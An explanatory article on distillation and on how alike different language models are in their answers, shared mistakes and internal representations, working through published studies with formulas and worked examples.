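# Do different language models reason alike, and what does their likeness mean for distilling one from another?

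## What does it mean for two models to be alike, and what is distillation?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, one small piece at a time. In distillation, engineers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. Models from rival organisations often give similar answers and make the same mistakes, even when neither was trained on the other's outputs. One explanation, shared statistics, is that the models learned the same regularities in text. Another, shared thinking, is that they reach their answers by the same internal steps. Knowing how far each explanation holds would help show why distillation works and what else a student learns from its teacher.

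### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. This gives probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The capital of France is", which a model might continue with "Paris" and then a full stop. The software picks "Paris" from the distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again to get the full stop.

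A language model turns text into logits through a stack of layers. Each layer is a function that takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and outputs another list. A model's representation of a piece of text at a given layer is the vector of activations it computes for that text at that layer.

A layer's computation depends on its weights, which start as random numbers. Pretraining adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu (2025) credits this stage with language use, broad reasoning and world knowledge. Post-training then brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions or working through mathematics problems. Many models also produce written reasoning, which is step-by-step text before the answer. Written reasoning is output like any other text, and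 two models can write the same steps even if they computed the answer differently.

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can still make different mistakes after training. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained ten speech-recognition networks with the same design, training procedure and data, but different starting weights. A single network classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, while the average of the ten networks' predictions got 61.1% right. The average could do better only because the networks made different mistakes.

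### Four kinds of likeness

Two models can be alike in the answers they give. This likeness is the easiest to measure and also the easiest to overrate, because accurate models agree simply by being right. If two models each answer 90% of a test correctly, they must agree on at least 80% of it. Comparing answers also misses differences in the probabilities behind them. If the software always takes the most probable token, a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will both answer "Paris".

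Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models are alike than shared correct answers. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two models that keep choosing the same wrong one have something in common besides accuracy.

Models can also be alike in how they represent their inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call this representational similarity and distinguish it from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. Outputs are simple to compare because "Paris" means the same thing in both models' outputs. Activations are harder to compare because the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so the twelfth number in one model's vector doesn't correspond to the twelfth in another's. Two representations may also look unrelated only because one is rotated relative to the other, for example by 90 degrees. Researchers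 therefore compare how inputs are arranged relative to one another, for instance by checking whether inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

Finally, two models can be alike in the internal steps that produce their answers, meaning which intermediate quantities their layers compute and how each is used to compute the next. To say that two models think alike is to claim that they share these steps, which none of the other similarities guarantees.

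School arithmetic shows why. Anna and Ben both think that 17 + 5 is 13. Anna ignores columns and adds up every digit she sees: 1 + 7 + 5. Ben works column by column, but when a column comes to more than 9, he adds the two digits of its total. Here, 7 + 5 is 12, so he adds 1 + 2 to get 3, then puts the 1 from the tens column in front. They also agree that 18 + 6 is 15 and that 43 + 79 is 23. Their answers differ only on sums like 21 + 39, where Anna gets 15 and Ben gets 51. They may even copy every sum onto paper in the same columns, and so represent the input identically, but still calculate differently.

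Real teachers have confused these two methods. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, built a game in which teachers diagnose a simulated pupil from its answers. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13, tested the pupil on 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and concluded that it was using Ben's method. The program then set 21 + 39, and the pupil answered 15. All the pupil's answers fit Anna's method. Brown and colleagues blamed the team's choice of test problems, which were too similar to the first example. Klabunde and colleagues similarly warn that when networks agree closely on one set of inputs, it may mean only that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

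Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. However, models with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations. A high representational similarity score can also mislead, because every such measure ignores certain differences by design and may ignore one that matters.

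It can be hard to tell whether two networks follow the same internal steps, even when they are small enough for researchers to take apart completely. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, much as a clock adds hours and starts again after 12. Most of the networks placed the 59 numbers around a circle. The researchers reported that some networks then followed a "Clock" method, which adds the two numbers' angles, while others followed a "Pizza" method, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers and finds the slice of the disc it falls in. The Pizza method should struggle with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, and one network's logits did depend on distance in this way. When the researchers stripped that network down to a single circle,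 the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Later work disputes whether the Clock and Pizza networks are a clean case of the same representation with different steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the networks differ in low-level detail but both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the Pizza's disc in the supposed Clock network as well. On their account, both designs learn the same algorithm, and the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. A claim that two models take the same steps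 therefore needs to specify the level of detail.

### Distillation

Hinton and colleagues wanted to compress a large network, or the average of many networks, into one small enough to serve many users. They argued that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers contain information about how it generalises. For example, a network may give a picture of a BMW only a small chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still far higher than the chance it gives to a carrot. The probabilities from the large network, called the teacher, include this information, which the label "BMW" leaves out.

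The trouble is that the informative probabilities are often minute. Hinton and colleagues imagine a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Their remedy was to divide the logits z by a "temperature" T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At T = 20 the 3 gets about half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 a little over a third as much, so the student has something to learn from. The student then trains on a weighted sum of two terms:

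loss = w · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − w) · H(true label, student at 1)

Here H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives little probability to what the target favours. Softened targets shrink the gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) by a factor of about T², and the factor T² compensates for this. Results were generally best with most of the weight on the teacher's term. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

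For language models the same idea applies at every token, and developers now distil in both pretraining and post-training. Those who have the teacher's full probabilities can train the student to match the whole next-token distribution at each position. If they have only text that the teacher wrote, they train the student to predict that text, including any written reasoning. Lu notes that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so both methods have the same target. But the probabilities give much more information per token. If the teacher wrote "big", for example, the text doesn't show that "large" was just as likely. Unlike training on text, comparing probabilities directly requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, took teacher and student from the same model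 family.

To match distributions, one needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P, summed over all tokens v:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

KL divergence is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and, unlike an ordinary distance, it changes when P and Q swap places. In forward KL, P is the teacher and Q the student. The penalty is heavy wherever the teacher gives a token real probability and the student gives it almost none, so the student learns to cover everything the teacher might produce. In reverse KL, P is the student and Q the teacher. The penalty is heavy on tokens that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher, so a student can do well by concentrating on one of the teacher's likely outputs and dropping the rest.

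Suppose a teacher gives "big" and "large" a probability of 49.5% each and "purple" 1%. One student spreads its probability evenly over the three words, and another puts 98% on "big" and 1% on each of the others. The even student is closer to the teacher by forward KL (0.36 versus 1.59), but the lopsided student is closer by reverse KL (0.63 versus 0.91).

In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove that a student fully trained with forward KL ends up, on average, less certain than its teacher wherever it cannot match the teacher exactly. Reverse KL usually leaves the student more certain. When a student starts close to its teacher and can match it, the two directions train it in practically the same way. Researchers disagree about which direction is better for language models, and *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites studies on both sides.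 The softened term in the 2015 loss belongs with forward KL because the two differ only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone.

Distillation methods also differ in which model writes the training text. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes it. Lu compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions that a novice seldom reaches. A student that makes an early mistake the teacher would never make soon reaches contexts its training did not cover. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, like a coach grading the novice's own moves. Developers tend to pair off-policy text with forward KL and on-policy text with reverse KL, but Piskorz and colleagues stress that choosing who writes the text, and so which passages the models are compared on, is separate from choosing the KL direction,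 which determines how they are compared.

### What "independently trained" leaves open

Two models are independently trained if separate teams trained them from separate random starting weights. Same-origin models come from one base model or one training pipeline. Independently trained models can still have things in common.

Different models' pretraining text may overlap heavily, since most of it comes from the web. Zucchet and Linderman treat pretraining as a form of distillation in which the implicit teacher is the distribution the training text came from. On this view, two teams that gather much the same text give their models much the same teacher. Nearly all current language models are also transformers, networks in which each token's representation draws on those of other tokens through a mechanism called attention. This shared design could lead models to similar solutions even when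 their training data differ.

Some of the training text also comes from earlier models. Some of this text reaches the web unlabelled and ends up in pretraining collections. Developers also often publish the datasets they used for distillation, as Lu mentions, and anyone can train on them. Two teams with no contact may therefore have trained their models on text from the same teacher model, even though neither model was distilled from the other.

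## How alike are the answers and mistakes of different models?

Two accurate models have to agree on most questions that have one right answer. But open-ended requests, such as for a motto or a metaphor, have countless possible answers, so accuracy can't be the reason if models from rival companies keep giving the same ones.

### Answers to open-ended requests

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot. They ran more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and described 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and drew only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the distribution. These settings allow plenty of variety.

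The researchers scored how alike two answers were using an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

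The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models and saw one large group that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model sort the 750 answers by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers each appeared in under 20%, often in answers that offered several metaphors. In a set of answers from 43 models that Jiang's team shared with Schaeffer's, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The models were therefore even more alike on this request than the two groups suggest. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

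Their more serious objection concerns the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues give the scores of randomly paired answers, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a guide to the scale. But those pairs can answer unrelated requests, and any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore scored pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. A score of 0.71 between two models' answers therefore doesn't show that they had the same idea. Some likeness remains after this correction, because the original study's same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

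Another measure in the original study suggests that the models' answers are moderately alike. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 answers most like one another and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model had a manner entirely its own, and about 22, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate, if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

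Neither team compared the models with people, who have also long likened time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received. Wenger and Kenett did include people in a study of creative tasks, and found that models' answers were much more like one another than people's answers were (cited in Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*).

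The wording of the request matters too. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models they were poets known for startling imagery, or asked them to avoid whatever most language models would write. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea's share of answers with a clear main idea fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. The models could already produce less obvious metaphors, but by default they were far more likely to produce the obvious one.

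### Similar content in different words

A single similarity score doesn't show what two answers have in common. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. They compared 18 models on 279 requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, with at least 30 answers per model to each request. They first removed any style instructions from the requests, such as "write in bullet points", because these would have made the answers alike regardless of the model.

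Each measure gives a distance between two answers, but the distances come in different units. To put them on one scale, Qiu and colleagues calculate a normalised similarity:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

Here D_intra is the average distance between two answers by the same model to the same request, and D_inter is the average when two different models answer the same request. D_random is the average for pairs drawn from all models and all requests. N is 1 if different models' answers are no further apart than one model's own answers, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings and for the stock phrases that open an answer, the sums are:

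embeddings: (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.906

opening phrases: (0.357 − 0.324) / (0.357 − 0.068) = 0.033 / 0.289 ≈ 0.114

The published values, 0.905 and 0.115, differ slightly because the distances here are rounded. Some of the other measures fall in between:

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
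| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Shared short phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. They also advise reading N alongside the raw distances. N is high for embeddings largely because answers to unrelated requests are so far apart, but different models' answers are still about 1.7 times as far apart as one model's own. N is low for opening phrases because they depend little on the request, so a random pair, which usually comes from two different models, differs about as much as any other pair from two models. Yet the models do differ in their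 opening phrases, with a raw distance between models nearly five times the distance within one. Habits like these help classifiers guess which model wrote a text.

The researchers also asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, first for overall similarity and then for meaning and form separately. Overall ratings correlated more strongly with meaning (0.71, after allowing for form) than with form (0.33, after allowing for meaning). Embedding scores correlated with the ratings of meaning at only 0.42, compared with 0.61 for the sentence-by-sentence measure, and did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, yet the raters gave it 2 out of 5 overall. A high embedding score is therefore weak evidence that a reader would find two answers alike.

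Whether models are growing more alike also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026, one per year from each of five families of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The distance between answers by the same model fell significantly on 17 of the 25 measures and rose significantly on 5, so the models mostly repeated themselves more. The distance between different models rose significantly on 14 measures and fell significantly on 7. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which alone would have suggested convergence, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6% and the distance in closing phrases rose by 169%. Models did become more alike in some visible ways, such as their use of lists. The study can't establish the cause of the trend or how widely it holds, because the models' sizes and designs changed from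 year to year and the largest commercial models were left out.

Post-training seems to make models' answers more similar in content but less similar in style. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at successive stages of post-training. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after training on example answers, 0.172 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.164 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Over the later stages, the models increasingly differed in their use of headings and of opening and closing phrases. The Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so similar training data may account for some of the convergence.

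### Correcting for chance

Questions with one right answer allow a stricter test, because researchers can calculate how often two models would match from their accuracy alone. If two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore match on being right or wrong 82% of the time. For two models that are each 50% accurate, the figure is 50%.

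Geirhos and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Their measure, error consistency, asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two models reach:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two weaknesses. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models were. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different answers but are almost identical. Their own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the same fraction and changes what goes into it:

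observed = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

expected = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average over questions of 1 / (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In these formulas, p₁(o) is the probability the first model gives option o, and p̄₁ is the average probability it gives the right option. The observed term is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own distribution. The expected term is the same chance for two independent models that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for such a pair, positive if the models agree more than such a pair would, and negative if they agree less.

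Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always putting all their probability on one option. They are both right on 86 questions and both wrong on six, and they pick the same wrong option on four of those six. Since they are both right or both wrong on 92 questions, their error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56. They choose the same option on only 90 questions, and CAPA's expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. CAPA is therefore about 0.46, which is lower than error consistency because the models gave different wrong answers to two questions.

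Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy both on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic and professional questions, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On MMLU-Pro, it rose in all 14 subjects.

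Growing confidence can't be the whole explanation for this trend, because the trend also appeared when Goel and colleagues ignored the probabilities and used only each model's top choice. When the probabilities are included, growing confidence could produce such a trend on its own. Two identical models that give every option the same probability have a CAPA of 0, and their score would rise if they became surer of their answers.

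The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because their developers used similar instruction data. The base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, had a CAPA of 0.04, while the instruction-following versions had 0.17. The instruction-following version of Falcon Mamba, whose design doesn't use attention, had a CAPA of only 0.07 with Llama, compared with 0.17 for Falcon's transformer. Goel and colleagues still suspect that training data matter more than design, because among the base models Falcon Mamba was most like Falcon's transformer, but they compared too few models to be sure.

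### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42.3%. Chance is only 12.7% there because most questions have ten options. Both averages are between a third and two-fifths of the way from chance to complete agreement.

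With other factors held constant, two models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points more on HELM. Models that shared a base architecture agreed another 7.6 points more on Hugging Face, where each model's architecture was public. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than two average models. On Hugging Face the difference was about 5 points. So agreement rises with accuracy even among models with different developers and designs, as Goel and colleagues also found.

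Some pairs of models look too similar to be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Such a close match is hard to explain unless the models have a common origin, and undisclosed links like this would raise the average agreement between supposedly unrelated models.

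Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. A model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges, and all gave higher scores to models with mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that a student gained more from a weaker teacher when the two made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, though some may have been unsuited to the job. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got no interview.

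### Shared mistakes inside the models

Different models might make the same mistakes just because they introduce the same errors when they turn what they have computed into words. If so, their errors should be more independent when answers are read directly from their activations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims from five datasets were true.

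The researchers measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. It depends on the models' error rates on false claims, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. A correlation of 0.25 doubles this to 8%.

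Gorbett and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the models' own answers so that each model called claims true as often as its probe did. Pairs of models then accepted 13.3% of false claims together, and pairs of probes accepted 9.1%. The probes' errors were no more independent, with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the models' answers. Pairs of probes accepted fewer false claims together because the probes were more accurate. The share they would accept together if their errors were independent was 5.4%, compared with 9.3% for the models, while the share due to correlation changed little, from 4.0% for the models to 3.7% for the probes.

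Training two probes on the same examples might itself make their errors alike. Gorbett and colleagues checked this by training the probes on separate halves of the data, and the correlation between their errors stayed about the same. With a second type of probe, it fell slightly. The similarity in mistakes therefore extends beyond the models' wording to their activations, although a probe shows only what information it can extract from those activations, not how the model computed it.

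Choosing models from different families made little difference to false agreement. It reduced the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the second type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Someone choosing a second model to check the first would gain more by prioritizing accuracy than by choosing a different developer.

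### Could the questions explain the shared mistakes?

Two models may choose the same wrong answer because of something in the test, such as the letters beside the options. If both guess "A" when they are stuck, their answers will match even if they have nothing in common on the subject itself. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. After overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular letters, but it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preference is a reason to shuffle the options, but it can't explain much of the agreement among hundreds of models.

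Wrong answer keys are a bigger worry, because they could make mistakes look more alike as models improve, which is the trend that Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues reported. Suppose that three questions in a hundred have the wrong option marked as correct. Two perfect models would give the same correct answers to those three questions and be marked wrong each time. The three questions would be a small share of the mistakes for models marked wrong on 40 questions, but half of them for models marked wrong on six.

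Two findings suggest that bad labels are not the main reason models make the same mistakes. Bad labels should be most common among the questions that the fewest models get "right", but Goel and colleagues found that CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest questions than on the rest. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation between models' errors of 0.28 on a dataset of simple, carefully checked statements and 0.24 on the dataset with the least reliable labels. If labelling mistakes were producing the correlation, it should be higher on the dataset with the least reliable labels.

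Gorbett and colleagues also found shared errors without using an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72." If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, they share an error. On three datasets, these contradictions proved that at least 2% to 11% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. According to the labels, the true figure was 8% to 37%. The contradictions show that the models share errors, but not that they share more than chance would produce.

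The hardest objection to answer is that some wrong options are more tempting than others. Most people who get the capital of Australia wrong, for example, say Sydney. Suppose the options are Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart, and that 80% of wrong answers are Sydney and 10% are each of the other two. Two people who err independently will then give the same wrong answer 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time. That is more than the 60% average on HELM, yet it would not show that the two people think alike. CAPA has the same weakness, because its expected term also treats all wrong options as equally likely. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to being right.

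*ADAGE* (2026), a test of 14 models on analogy questions, directly shows the effect of tempting wrong options. When several models got a question wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong option. In Arabic, options written as near-matches attracted 34.4% of the errors, compared with 26.9% for options drawn from unrelated groups. In Amharic, where the models did little better than chance, the errors were spread almost evenly over the types of wrong option. So a wrong option may be tempting only to a model that has learned enough to find it plausible. Two models tempted by the same option are alike in that respect, though the likeness may come only from similar training text.

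Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, asked how much of the agreement remains after allowing for temptation. One of them, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together:

probability that model j judges option i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

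Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the option is to judge, and aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Judging an option correctly means choosing it if it is right and not choosing it if it is wrong. Sydney would be hard to reject, so two models that both chose it would no longer count as surprisingly alike.

With this correction, most of the excess agreement on both leaderboards shrank substantially, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. This seems to conflict with Goel and colleagues, who found that difficulty hardly affected similarity. But they considered only how hard each question was as a whole, while Jo and colleagues also accounted for how attractive each option was.

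However, the method uses the models themselves to learn which options are tempting, so it will treat a misconception they all share as a property of the question. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data. When they ran the method on those models alone, they found almost no excess agreement. The estimated likeness among OpenAI's models rose as the researchers added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of the questions can attribute any pattern of agreement to them.

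Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether HELM's models are independent after accounting for difficulty, or so alike that the method can't detect their likeness. Settling this would require a measure of how tempting each wrong option is that doesn't come from language models, such as how often people choose it.

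## How alike are models on the inside?

Gorbett and colleagues found that two models' mistakes remain correlated even when a probe extracts the answers from their activations. But a probe detects one property, such as whether a claim is true. To compare whole representations, researchers give two models the same inputs and check whether both arrange them in the same way.

### Two measures of likeness

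Suppose two models each turn the same n texts into vectors. Nearest-neighbour overlap looks at which texts lie closest together. For each text i, one lists its k nearest texts in the first model, N₁(i), and its k nearest in the second, N₂(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

overlap = average over i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

It is 1 if every text has the same neighbours in both models. How far away those neighbours are makes no difference.

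Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of texts. The first step is to subtract a model's average vector from each of its vectors. The next is to take the inner product of every pair, which is positive if two vectors point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. The results fill a table with one row and one column per text. If K is the first model's table and L is the second's, then:

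CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating a model's vectors, or stretching them all equally, doesn't change CKA.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Imagine two models that represent each word by a single number:

| Model | cat | dog | bus | train | apple | pear |
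|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. But CKA is only 0.25, because the vehicles lie between the animals and the fruit in model A, while the animals lie between the vehicles and the fruit in model B.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, text and pictures are the shadows, and models are learning about the world that casts them.

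The first experiment compared 78 vision models by nearest-neighbour overlap, using ten neighbours for each of 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 image tasks were more like one another than the weaker models were.

In the second experiment, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to each vision model and the pictures' captions to each language model. They scored each pair of models by how often pictures that lay near each other in the vision model had captions that lay near each other in the language model. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best score. The score rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text, and it was also higher for better vision models. In a separate test, detailed captions gave a higher score than short summaries of them.

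The highest scores were only about 0.16, so two models shared, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours. Random neighbours would give about 0.01, so the models were far more alike than chance would make them. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models that process the same kind of input. They argued that CKA is too strict because it also depends on the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Other researchers later reported growing likeness using global measures such as CKA, which take all pairs of inputs into account.

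### Why large models can look more alike than they are

Those reports have a statistical problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with the models' width (the number of entries in their vectors) and depth (the number of layers), even if the models have nothing in common.

Width matters because random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always close to perpendicular. In a wide enough model, a table comparing unrelated inputs therefore has large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small numbers elsewhere. Two such tables look alike just because every input resembles itself.

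The size of the effect is easy to estimate in an idealised case. Suppose both models have d features, all independent and all with a variance of 1, and the features of one model are unrelated to those of the other. CKA can also be written in terms of covariances, which measure how far two features vary together:

CKA = (sum of squared covariances between the models) / √(the same sum within model 1 × the same sum within model 2)

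Every true covariance between the models is zero. When one estimates it from n inputs, however, the estimate is off by chance, and its square averages about 1/n. There are d² pairs of features, so the numerator is about d²/n. Within each model, the d variances add about d to the sum, and the chance covariances add another d²/n. This gives:

expected CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

For 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models of width 1,024 would score about 0.51, and two of width 4,096 would score 4,096/5,096, or about 0.80. Chance overlap for ten neighbours is 10/999, or about 0.01, at any width, because each neighbour on one list has a 10-in-999 chance of being on the other.

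Real activations are less evenly spread than this. A few directions often account for much of the variation, which has the same effect as a smaller width. If the variation were spread over the equivalent of 200 equal directions, the same formula would give 200/1,200, or about 0.17. Still, when Gröger and colleagues compared vision models on the same 1,024 pictures, they found that the score expected by chance rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

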